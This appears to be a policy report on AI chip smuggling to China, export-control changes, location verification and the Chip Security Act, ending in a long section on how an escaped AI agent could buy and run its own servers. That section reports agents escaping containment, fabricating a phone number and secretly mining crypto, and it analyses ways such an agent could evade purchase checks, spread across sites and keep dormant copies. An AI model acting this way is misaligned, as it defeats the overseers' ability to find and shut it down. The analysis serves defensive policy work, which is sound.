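Epoch AI's estimate for *S* is 466,000 chips by the end of 2025, with a range of 211,000 to 1.1 million. The public cases from that period give only a very low minimum for *F*. The two failed Thai orders, the goods detained in New Jersey and the two stopped Janford shipments come to roughly 10,000 chips, if each Thai server held eight. On that count, only about 2 percent of chips would have been stopped.

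Later seizures would not change these estimates much. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October, Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported another interception. In both cases the shipper had declared the servers as components, and they were headed elsewhere in Asia.

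The 2 percent figure is almost certainly far too low, because it leaves out every order that a seller quietly refused. The public evidence doesn't rule out that sellers turned away orders for another 450,000 chips, which would make the true share about half.

Repeat attempts would distort that share. If a buyer approaches four sellers for the same 100 chips and three refuse, three quarters of the attempts have failed, but the buyer has all 100 chips. To correct for this, an analyst would have to link orders placed under different company names to the same buyer, which is difficult when the names are meant to hide the connection.

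Nobody has all the information needed to estimate how many chips got through. Nvidia and each server maker know which orders they refused, but distributors and small resellers hold their own records. A seller rarely learns whether a customer it refused was a smuggler or an honest company with poor paperwork, because no goods move and nobody investigates. Customs agencies can count only the chips they seized.

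Grunewald and Fist recommended that BIS require notification when restricted chips are exported, reexported or change owners, and that chips outside the United States periodically prove they are not in China. Both measures would give a much better estimate of *S*. To learn about *F*, BIS would also need reports of refused orders. It could measure refusals more directly by placing test orders from invented companies and counting how many sellers refuse.

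## What happened when the rules changed

The controls have changed several times, which allows some before-and-after comparisons. The US government banned the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July. It began considering licences for the H200 in January 2026, and prosecutors brought two of their largest cases that March. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the rules, because demand for AI chips was rising throughout and Nvidia kept releasing better ones.

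### The H20 ban of 2025

The H20 was the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy legally. If companies that lost access to it turned to smugglers, the gray market should have grown during the ban and shrunk afterwards. At first sight, it did. The $1 billion worth of chips reported by the Financial Times entered China in roughly the three months of the ban, and the trade in smuggled B200s slowed in July, when Nvidia said it expected to resume H20 sales.

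Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. Legal H20 imports had supplied about 220,000 H100e since the chip's introduction in 2024, or at least 43,000 in an average three months. Smugglers may therefore have brought in about as much computing power as the ban kept out. But many of the smuggled chips would probably have come in even without the ban, so they did not all replace H20s.

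Nobody made a comparable count for the months before the ban, so the $1 billion figure alone is not enough to establish that smuggling rose. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 is 169,000 chips, or about 42,000 a quarter, which is more than the reporters documented during the ban. Smuggling did not necessarily fall, because Epoch AI was estimating the whole trade and the reporters could see only part of it. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is higher, at 280,000 chips, but it is not separate evidence that the ban increased smuggling, because its model allows for larger sellers during the ban based on what the Financial Times found.

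The B200 also reached Chinese distributors that May and quickly became the most popular smuggled chip. It was far more powerful than the H20, so it would have attracted buyers even if the H20 had stayed legal. The AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on May 15, which gave anyone buying through Southeast Asia a reason to hurry. The $510 million of servers in the Super Micro indictment allegedly went to China in the weeks around that deadline.

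The period after the ban is even harder to interpret, because China soon restricted H20 imports itself. Epoch AI says lifting the ban seemed to reduce demand for smuggled chips at first, but it is unclear whether demand recovered when H20 sales did not resume. The apparent drop in July came when Nvidia had only announced that it hoped to sell the H20 again, so some buyers were apparently willing to wait for a weaker chip if they could get it legally.

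### Licensed sales of the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put President Trump's decision on the H200 into effect in January. Officials used to presume that they would refuse a licence for such chips, but they now judge each application from China or Macau on its merits.

If licensed sales were displacing smuggling, the price of a smuggled H200 should have fallen towards the legal price. Public reports mostly give prices for the B300, so nobody can check this directly, but indirect evidence suggests that licensed sales have displaced little smuggling. In December 2026, almost a year after the change, traders in Shenzhen were still offering H200s, H100s and even A100s to customers who could not get a B300, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of a South China Morning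 Post report. Prices for servers with A100s, which are much weaker than the H200, had tripled by the spring, which would be surprising if H200s were easy to buy legally.

Several things may explain this. Only approved customers can buy under licence, which leaves out military buyers and probably many small companies. The Chinese government also discouraged imports. The 25 percent tariff makes the legal chip more expensive if the seller passes it on. In late 2025 a smuggled B300 server cost only about 20 percent more than one in the United States, so a legal H200 might have been no cheaper than a smuggled one.

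The H200 is also a generation behind the B300, so a company that wants the newest chips may keep going to smugglers no matter how many H200s it can buy legally. A fairer test of whether legal supply reduces smuggling would need large, steady deliveries to ordinary Chinese companies, and there is no good public evidence that these happened. Large buyers may be losing interest anyway. 方 cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have started to move their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips.

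### Prices and stock after the arrests of 2026

The price of a B300 server in China nearly doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, to about $1.1 million. Most of that rise came by April, the month after prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder. *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, attributed the June price mainly to the American crackdown on shipments through third countries. The price had reached $2.8 million by November 9, according to Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026).

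Most of this increase came before BIS issued its new rule on November 16, so the rule cannot have caused it, although some traders may have expected the rule. Enforcement had been getting stricter for months, with the charges in Taiwan, the Earthmade arrest and the seizures in Malaysia. In early November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia had also told cloud companies they must earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China.

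Higher prices alone don't show whether tighter enforcement or stronger demand was the main cause. Tighter enforcement should have reduced the number of servers reaching China, while stronger demand should have kept it steady or raised it. SemiAnalysis's reading of the trade statistics puts visible shipments in 2026 at $11 billion or more, which suggests that a great many servers still got through. Demand therefore probably explains much of the price increase, though an annual total could hide a sharp fall in the autumn.

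Scarcer stock is a clearer sign of enforcement. The Shenzhen traders said in December that the B300 had sold out. Vendors in the same city had quoted prices for it days earlier, but they may not have had the servers yet. In 2024, by contrast, a trader there could promise to deliver restricted chips in two weeks.

There is less evidence of new routes. Flying Tiger allegedly switched routes between batches. It may have been adapting to enforcement, or it may have been using a different buyer's arrangements. BIS's new list of risky destinations includes Brazil, which is not in any of the main public cases. Officials may know of an undisclosed route there, or they may expect smugglers to try Brazil next.

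### The rule of November 2026

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling, and Reuters described the department as scrambling to show that it was acting (The Straits Times, *US to curb China’s access to AI chips*, 2026). As an interim final rule, it took effect on November 19 while BIS was still inviting comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

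The rule requires a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. A buyer is exempt if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the transaction must still be reported.

Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must also investigate their customers, including whether they have any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. A seller would have to ask who ultimately owns a company like Megaspeed.

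The rule also limits renting out computing power. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Now an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

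"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Data centres that pool their resources count as one. The 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech used in Jakarta would total at least three times the limit.

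A data centre that starts such rentals after buying its chips also needs a licence. A data centre that was already providing them has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

| Earlier route | What the rule changes | What it leaves open |
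|---|---|---|
| A US company ships servers to a freight forwarder in Malaysia or Singapore (ALX, Earthmade) | The shipment needs a licence | False descriptions of the goods |
| A Southeast Asian cloud company buys more chips than it installs (suspected of Megaspeed) | Officials review purchases and sellers investigate ownership | Chips delivered before the rule |
| A front company buys inside the United States (Hao Global) | Nothing at the time of sale | The purchase itself |
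| Insiders help a Taiwanese buyer pass an inspection (Flying Tiger) | No new licence for sales in Taiwan | Most of the route |
| A Chinese company rents chips abroad (INF Tech) | Rentals above the limit need a licence | Smaller rentals and, apparently, chips in US data centres |

The licence requirement should work best against shipments like those of ALX and Earthmade. Before November, an exporter could declare a shipment to Malaysia without a licence, and customs officers had no obvious reason to object. Now they can stop the goods simply because the licence is missing.

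A buyer can still lie on a licence application. BIS visited only 54 foreign buyers before deciding on licences in fiscal year 2025, and it now has to judge sales to a region full of new data centres. If officials mostly read the documents that buyers submit, they will be in much the same position as Super Micro's compliance staff, who allegedly received false leases. But officials don't earn bonuses on sales, and lying to the government is riskier than lying to a salesperson.

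Smugglers could also exploit the exemption for American buyers. Hao Global and Janford were both American companies, at least on paper. A similar company could claim to be opening a data centre in Malaysia and avoid needing a licence. The required report would give investigators a record of the sale, but perhaps only after the servers had left.

The limits on renting could even increase smuggling, as the H20 ban may have done. A Chinese company that used to rent chips legally in Malaysia must now use Chinese chips, find a smaller rental or buy smuggled hardware.

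### How to tell whether the rule works

The market reacted within days. Nvidia told server makers to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary. Stan reports that owners also put thousands of B300s up for sale and that data centres in Asia offered spare capacity to American customers.

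Rents offer the best early comparison between China and the United States. The cost of renting a B300 rose by almost 10 percent in China between mid-November and early December, according to 方, while in the United States it fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. A worldwide shortage would have pushed both up. The rule seems to have made computing power scarcer in China, but the rents don't yet show how it affected smuggling. The spare Asian capacity also probably helped lower American rents.

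Chips sold after November 19 turning up in China would be the most direct evidence that the rule isn't working. Serial numbers make it possible to check, and Bloomberg used them to trace a rack in Shanghai to its manufacturer. Chips already in Malaysia by that date could keep reaching China for months, but they would be weak evidence about whether the new licences work.

Trade statistics could show whether the total has fallen. Analysts would need to add up China's imports of expensive servers from every country, because a fall in shipments from Malaysia might only mean that smugglers had moved to India or Japan. BIS could help by publishing how many licence applications it receives from the five countries, how many buyers it visits and how many it refuses. Even then, if smuggling falls while Nvidia's own halt is in force, it will be hard to tell whether the licences caused the fall.

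### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Licences, certificates and leases all depend partly on what the buyer says, whereas location verification relies on a physical measurement. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls location verification a key proposal for strengthening enforcement.

In the usual design, a server at a known location sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time, *t*. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The chip can therefore be no farther from the server than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, or about 150 kilometres for each millisecond of the round trip.

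If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 1,900 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be there. Servers in other places can narrow down the location further.

Someone hiding a chip can delay its reply to a location test, making it seem further away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than light allows. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is where it should be, while a slow one could come from a chip in China or one on a congested network in Malaysia. Repeating the test and using the fastest reply helps, because congestion only adds time.

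The method needs more precision in Taiwan, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese mainland at its closest point. A server there would need the chip's reply within about a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign the number.

Company-1 would have had difficulty passing this test, because the dummies in its warehouse could not have responded in place of the genuine chips. At Megaspeed the result might have been less clear, because a chip in an unopened box cannot respond either. Still, the test would have given Nvidia a list of chips that did not respond and a reason to insist on opening those boxes. It would not have identified the end user, since a chip in Malaysia passes whether a Malaysian or a Chinese company is renting it.

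### The Chip Security Act and the objections

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks on where exported chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. By mid-November, negotiators were considering including it in the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December, according to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

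The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The department could choose location signals, on-site audits or signed statements from companies, so the act could take effect without requiring location signals. Company-1 allegedly prepared for the last two kinds of check with dummies and false documents. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random. The criticism is sound, because advance notice makes it easier to prepare dummies and false documents.

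Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built an optional program that estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The program could help detect smuggled chips, but a customer planning to divert chips would have no reason to install it. It would be much more useful if Nvidia refused further orders from customers whose chips didn't reply regularly to its servers.

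The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Because the physics is simple, the remaining doubts are mostly about running the system reliably on hundreds of thousands of chips.

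Hackers might also attack the new software, and foreign customers might fear that Washington could use it to spy on them or switch off their chips. A basic version would only need to sign a random number, without reading the customer's data or being able to disable anything, and outside experts could inspect the code. The secret key is harder to protect. Anyone who extracted it could have a machine in Malaysia reply on behalf of a chip in China. If every chip had its own key, they would have to do this for each chip, which would make large-scale smuggling more expensive.

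The timing servers should cost little compared with chips that sell for around $35,000 each. The industry association is more worried about losing exports if customers choose hardware without tracking. Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, argue that reliable checks would increase sales and speed up export approvals. In their letter, they acknowledge that they would benefit from the bill, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik that cites NBC. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, so sales figures from a trial with a few large customers would be better evidence than either prediction.

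## What the record implies for a rogue AI agent buying hardware

The controls on Nvidia's chips exist to keep them out of China, but an AI agent that had escaped its developer would have no particular reason to send hardware there. It would need chips somewhere with enough electricity and an internet connection, and it might find them easiest to buy in the United States. The smuggling cases are still the best evidence of how sellers treat a buyer who conceals who will run the chips, but some of that evidence applies to a rogue agent much better than the rest.

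### The claim that an agent could buy its own computers

An escaped agent has to run on somebody's hardware. One common proposal for stopping it is to make cloud companies check their customers, so that it cannot rent any. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. It describes how such agents might still multiply by earning money, spending it on computing power and running more copies of themselves. METR looked for a decisive barrier to this and did not find one.

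METR accepted that an agent would have trouble buying chips because it is not a legal person, but doubted that basic identity checks would stop it, since a company can buy on behalf of almost anyone. It also noted that anyone can buy gaming graphics cards in a shop, and estimated that these made up about 10 percent of the computing capacity available for running AI models. As for money, METR calculated that agents with 5 percent of the market for one common kind of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

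*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines such a system more formally. It works without real-time human oversight, gets and spends its own resources without a fixed human sponsor, adapts to changing conditions, and can move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down. An agent that owned its hardware would not depend on a cloud company, but the hardware would have to be kept at a physical address.

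The claim is incomplete because an agent must already be running on something to place an order. A server takes days or weeks to arrive, and then someone has to install it. If cloud companies could deny an escaped agent all computing power, it would stop running before the delivery came. An agent would therefore need to rent or steal computing power for several weeks before it could run on hardware it bought, so buying is not quite an alternative to renting or stealing.

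People also disagree about how much the threat matters. Agents that relied on whatever hardware they could buy would have far less computing power than the leading AI companies, and the more they bought, the easier they would be to find. But an agent does not need a large company's computing power to commit fraud or to be hard to get rid of. How much the threat matters depends partly on how many chips an agent needs, and the smuggling record is more reassuring about large purchases than small ones.

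### What agents could do by late 2026

No publicly known agent has been in a position to order a server for itself. According to *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), agents have already broken into other people's systems and broken out of the environments meant to hold them, but a full escape is still hypothetical.

The breakouts have been serious, however. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee agents will stay inside their test environments. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counts three major incidents but objects that the word "rogue" makes software sound human. The objection is fair, but buying hardware doesn't depend on what an agent intends, if it intends anything.

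The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, found that AI models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to get access to cloud computing. These checks are hard for an agent mainly because it has no face or passport, and a better model would lack them too. The report put the doubling time for the length of tasks that agents can complete at seven months, while *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) puts it at roughly four. At those rates, agents in December could handle tasks about three to six times as long as in February, but an identity check is not a long task, so this growth would not by itself help them pass one.

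Ordinary paperwork is a weaker obstacle. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere told an agent to develop an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store. It succeeded for about $1,000, with one human intervention that turned out to be unnecessary. In a separate instance, the agent made up a phone number when it could have asked its operators for the real one, and nobody noticed until they read the logs. The app was harmless, but a seller who accepts an end-use certificate without checking it could be deceived in much the same way.

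Bollinger and colleagues concluded in June that agents could not yet copy themselves fully autonomously using publicly available techniques, although they could complete many of the component tasks. A newer METR study looked at agents inside AI companies and, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, found that models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic could start "minimal rogue deployments", for example to get more computing power. Such an agent would be using chips its developer had already bought, so no check on buyers would affect it.

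### What carries over from the smuggling cases

Most of the checks in the smuggling cases consisted of someone reading what the buyer had written. Hao Global used false certificates to obtain chips worth tens of millions of dollars, and the group around Benlin Yuan seems to have expected to produce a form or a website whenever asked. Language models are very good at writing plausible documents, so these checks would, if anything, be less effective against an AI buyer than they were against the smugglers.

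Hao Global also had to lie about where the chips were going, which an agent might not need to do. An agent that wanted servers in Ohio could truthfully say that they would stay there, so the sale would need no licence. Export rules would not apply even if the seller guessed that the customer was an AI agent, though fraud law might if the money was stolen.

An agent that kept its hardware in one country would also avoid the officials who have stopped the most shipments. Public reports describe two orders that failed before the seller handed anything over, both placed by Tommy Shad English for Thai companies. They describe at least eight consignments that officials stopped after that point: two in New Jersey, two in the Janford case, two in Malaysia, one in Atlanta and one in Taiwan. In nearly all of these cases the goods were leaving a country or about to leave it. The comparison understates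 how much sellers do, because orders they quietly refuse rarely become public. But it suggests that a buyer who didn't move hardware across a border would avoid much of the enforcement that has worked.

Small purchases attract less attention than large ones. In the best example of a seller and a chip maker questioning a buyer, the order was for 750 servers. The strictest inspections in the public record applied to orders of similar size or orders above a set number of machines.

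Some useful hardware is also outside the controls. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates that ten V100s, Nvidia chips from 2017, would provide more than enough computing power for all the kinds of AI-assisted attack it examines. Ten of them cost only thousands of dollars on eBay. The study is about people misusing small models, and it acknowledges that no one has fully proved that models of that size are good enough. An escaped agent based on a leading model could not run on ten V100s. But *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that each generation of models brings self-replication closer to being possible on cheap, widely available hardware. If that continues, checks on the newest servers will cover a shrinking share of the machines a rogue agent could use.

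### What smugglers had that an agent would lack

The smugglers also had a lot of help, and much of it would be hard for an agent to get.

| What smugglers had | What it did for them | Could an agent do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| People to sign papers and answer questions | English and Hsu provided certificates; Sun allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant | Only if the seller never insists on dealing with a person |
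| People to receive and move goods | Warehouse crews relabelled boxes and loaded trucks | No, but it would need fewer if the hardware stayed in one place |
| An established company | Company-1 and Megaspeed could order thousands of servers | Probably, for a small order; Hao Global had done no business for almost ten years |
| Bank accounts | Customers abroad paid the buyer, and the buyer paid the seller | Probably not when buying new servers from a large seller |
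| Accomplices at the seller | Allegedly helped Company-1 and Flying Tiger through inspections | Yes, if the order is too small for an inspection |
| Rich customers | Sent tens of millions of dollars to buy chips | Only if it could earn or steal the money |
| A destination beyond the reach of US police | Chips could keep running after the arrests | Yes, but police could then take the hardware |

An AI agent could hire people for some of this. In Bollinger and colleagues' profile, a rogue agent is difficult to investigate because it has no associates or communications network to map and no one to question. But an agent that buys hardware needs people to accept the delivery, plug in the machines and replace the parts that fail, and each of them is a possible witness. In New Jersey, people in similar positions told investigators much of what they needed to know.

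A helper hired by an agent might not know there was anything to report. Moving unlabelled boxes of Nvidia chips for cash looks suspicious, but installing servers for a start-up is an ordinary job, and the installer may never meet the client. That would make helpers easier for an agent to find than for a smuggler, but also less loyal. Someone who thinks they work for a normal company has no reason to lie to an inspector, whereas several people around Company-1 allegedly staged a warehouse.

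An agent would also have trouble enforcing its agreements. The smugglers in New Jersey believed the undercover officer had stolen their goods and offered $1 million to get them back. If a helper kept $2 million worth of servers, an agent could not send anyone to the warehouse, and going to the police or a court would draw attention to the agent.

An agent buying hardware for itself would have trouble funding the purchase at any scale. The smugglers mostly spent their customers' money, and more than $50 million of Hao Global's funds came from China. The agent would have no customer and would have to find the whole sum elsewhere. At least one agent has shown a small sign of looking for income. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that an Alibaba-affiliated research team found an agent attempting to mine cryptocurrency without permission during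 training, though this falls far short of raising enough money for servers. METR reached its figure of hundreds of millions of dollars a year by assuming that agents would compete successfully with experienced criminals.

The lack of inside help matters most for large orders. Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, allegedly with help from a co-founder of Super Micro. Flying Tiger needed people at both Nvidia and Super Micro to get 130 servers. These cases are poor evidence that an agent could do the same, because both buyers had the inside help that an agent would find hardest to get. Hao Global is a better comparison. It had an empty office, a false certificate and no known accomplice at its supplier, but its owner was a real person who could open bank accounts and sign his name.

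### What ten servers would cost and run

At the price in the failed Thai order, which was about $170 million for 750 servers, or roughly $227,000 each, ten servers would cost $2.27 million. Before the autumn of 2026, gray-market prices were commonly 1.3 to 2 times the normal price, which would bring the cost of ten to between $2.9 million and $4.5 million.

An agent would pay the premium only if it bought in China or somewhere else with a similar shortage. In the United States it could pay the ordinary price, so the export controls would not affect it in this respect either. The Thai price is somewhat low for current hardware. A fifth of those servers held chips that needed no licence for China, and newer B300 servers cost about $550,000 each in the United States in April 2026. Ten would cost about $5.5 million there, or around $10 million at the Chinese price that month.

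How many copies of a model ten servers could run depends mainly on memory. If each server has eight H100s with 80 gigabytes apiece, that is 640 gigabytes per server and 6.4 terabytes in all. Assuming one byte for each of the model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training), a copy needs as many bytes as it has parameters, plus some memory for intermediate results.

| Size of model | Memory for its parameters | Hardware for one copy | Copies on ten servers |
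|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 70 gigabytes | Two chips | 40 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | Two servers | 5 |
| 5 trillion parameters | 5 terabytes | Ten servers | 1 |

The first row describes a mid-sized model that anyone can download, and the second is typical of the largest downloadable models. The third is a guess at a leading closed model, since the companies that make those models do not publish their size. One copy of a model can work on many tasks at once, so even the hardware in the last row would give an agent the equivalent of more than one worker. But a model spread over ten servers needs fast connections between them, and one broken machine could stop it.

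Ten servers would therefore be enough for an agent to survive on. They hold 80 chips, which is very few by the standards of the industry or the smuggling trade. Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips equals more than 5,800 purchases of that size.

| Lot | Chips | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A student's luggage | 6 | Passed through Singapore customs |
| Purchases by Chinese universities and institutes over six and a half months | 56 | Contracts signed; delivery unproven |
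| **Ten servers** | **80** | |
| The smaller New Jersey shipment | 85 | Detained after an employee told agents about it |
| One Earthmade order | 216, if each server held eight | Allegedly bought for China |
| Janford's first two shipments | 400 | Allegedly reached China |
| Flying Tiger's order | 1,040, if each server held eight | More than half allegedly reached China |
| The first Thai order | 6,000, if each server held eight | Seller and chip maker questioned it; never completed |

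An order for ten servers would have required a site inspection under the rules that Nvidia and Super Micro applied in Taiwan, where the threshold was eight. Some sellers may have no such rule. The ten servers would draw about 100 kilowatts before cooling, roughly as much as 80 average American homes. That is too much for most offices but small for a commercial data centre, and a hundredth of the load at which BIS recommends more scrutiny.

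A larger purchase would look quite different to a seller. An agent would need about 6,600 H100s, or 825 servers, to have just 1 percent of the computing power that xAI had at the end of 2025. At the Thai price, those would cost $187 million, slightly more than the order that led a chip maker to look for the end user in Thailand. An agent could try to reach the same total through many small orders, as Earthmade allegedly did, but it would need somewhere to put machines that draw 8 megawatts, and many more people would have a chance to notice.

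### When late discovery is still useful

Smuggling investigations have been slow. Agents arrested Hsu about seven months after his first purchases, and ALX allegedly exported chips for almost three years before the arrests. This delay seriously weakens an export control, because once the chips are in China, American police cannot seize them and Chinese police have no obvious reason to. An arrest can deter other smugglers, but the customers keep the chips they already have.

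Police could still reach a rogue agent's servers in Ohio or Malaysia when investigators worked out who had bought them. Suppose the servers last five years. The agent would lose 88 percent of their working life if police switched them off after seven months, and 40 percent if it took police three years. A smuggler's customer in China would lose nothing in either case. A check that lets the buyer through but leaves a good record of the sale is therefore much more useful against a rogue agent than against a smuggler.

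Officials may also be able to act sooner than arrest dates suggest. Epoch AI notes that the indictment came long after a BIS hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1. Prosecutors need time to build a case for a jury, but someone trying to stop a dangerous program only needs legal grounds to disconnect it. A false identity, stolen money or stolen model files would probably be enough. The grounds would be less obvious if the agent had earned its money honestly and a real company owned the servers.

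*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) supports the hopeful part of this argument. It says that shutting down an AI system is relatively straightforward if the system is confined to data centres, but that finding every copy might be effectively impossible if it has spread to personal computers. The timing argument is therefore fairly strong for ten H100 servers in a rented cage at a data centre, but weak for thousands of gaming cards in different buildings.

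Delay would also do more harm if the agent used the time to grow. If it started with ten servers and earned enough to double its hardware every six months, it would have about 22 servers after seven months and 640 after three years. That growth rate is only an illustration, and it would require spending tens of millions of dollars in the last six months alone. With growth like this, the first few months after an escape matter far more than the later ones, which is not true of a chip already in China.

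Several sites are also harder to shut down than one. If an agent had hardware in ten places and investigators had an independent 80 percent chance of finding each, they would have only an 11 percent chance of finding them all (0.8¹⁰). In practice the finds would probably not be independent, because invoices, payments or network traffic at one site could lead investigators to the next, much as one arrested smuggler's phone can expose years of shipments. But an agent can start again from a single copy at one surviving site, whereas a smuggling ring that loses most of its members is badly damaged.

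Copies that are not running are a further problem. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containing a rogue system from neutralising it. Cutting off its computing power contains it, but dormant copies could remain on other devices and start again once the authorities relax. Storing a model is far cheaper than running one, since a terabyte of files fits on an ordinary disk. The authorities would therefore have to combine seizing the servers with lasting checks on who can get new ones. Point-of-sale controls would be more likely to work here than against smugglers, because sellers would know what they were looking for.

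All of this assumes that someone finds out about the rogue agent. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. Smuggling investigators knew that smuggling was going on, and they had evidence such as customs declarations and mismatched payments from China. Those advantages might be missing with a rogue agent. The first clue might have to come from the agent's developer, who should notice if the model's files have been copied outside its systems but may not.

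Owning hardware could make detection harder still. Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to the few companies that run leading models the most reliable place to look for a rogue agent. An agent that depends on one of those companies can also lose access instantly. Once it runs entirely on its own machines, most of that traffic disappears. A purchase of servers may be one of the last events an outsider could easily observe, so it is worth recording even if nothing seems wrong at the time.

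The timing argument also depends on a government being willing to act. Chinese officials have no reason to seize an H100 from a Chinese university, but they probably would not want an uncontrolled AI system running in Shanghai. In this respect, a rogue agent has fewer natural protectors than a smuggler. Still, a government might doubt an American warning, or prefer to study or use the system. Gruetzemacher notes that if states do not coordinate on an incident that crosses borders, the alternative is for one to violate another's sovereignty. BIS has already found it slow to investigate Megaspeed across Singapore and Malaysia, even though both are friendly countries.

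### Which checks would bind an AI buyer

Screening buyers against lists of known offenders would do almost nothing to stop a rogue agent, because a new company set up for it would not be on any list. End-use certificates would do little more at the time of sale. The remaining checks vary widely in how effective they would be, and none was designed to stop an AI agent from buying hardware.

BIS's November 2026 rule makes chip exporters and data centres investigate whether their customers have Chinese owners. An investigator looking for a Chinese parent company might not notice that no person was directing the business. A more useful check for catching a rogue agent would establish that a named person controls the company, can explain what the servers are for and accepts responsibility for them. An agent might hire someone to pose as that person, as smugglers did, but the seller would then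 have a real name and police would have someone to question. The chip maker in the Thai case went further and tried to confirm that the end user existed, a check that a hired name alone would not satisfy.

**Payment.** Banks have to verify who holds an account, so a seller who accepts only transfers from an account in the buyer's own name adds the bank's check to its own. The bank's check would probably be the hardest for an agent to pass without human help. The smuggling record gives less reason to expect that suspicious payments will be caught once an account is open. Hao Global kept buying for months with money from China, and the payments in the Californian cases became useful evidence mainly once investigators already had suspects. An agent's payments might look less suspicious, since the money would not have to come from China. The best warning sign would be a new company with millions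 of dollars and no visible investors or revenue, but in an AI boom some honest start-ups look like that for a while.

**Reporting by sellers.** None of the announcements in the broker cases credits a seller's report with starting the investigation, and a seller who reports a customer usually loses the sale. The Rogue Replication Timeline, a fictional offshoot of the scenario *AI 2027*, describes an extreme case. A powerful AI that the US government deployed for cyberattacks rents machines from a cloud company on its own, and the company notices. Reporting the AI would probably lead to confiscation without compensation, so the company or one of its employees copies the model and sells access to it instead. The incentive is realistic, although the story is not evidence and had about 100,000 rogue AIs running by November 2026, when no full escape had been confirmed. A reward for correct reports,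 or a promise to make up lost revenue, would cost little compared with the damage it might prevent.

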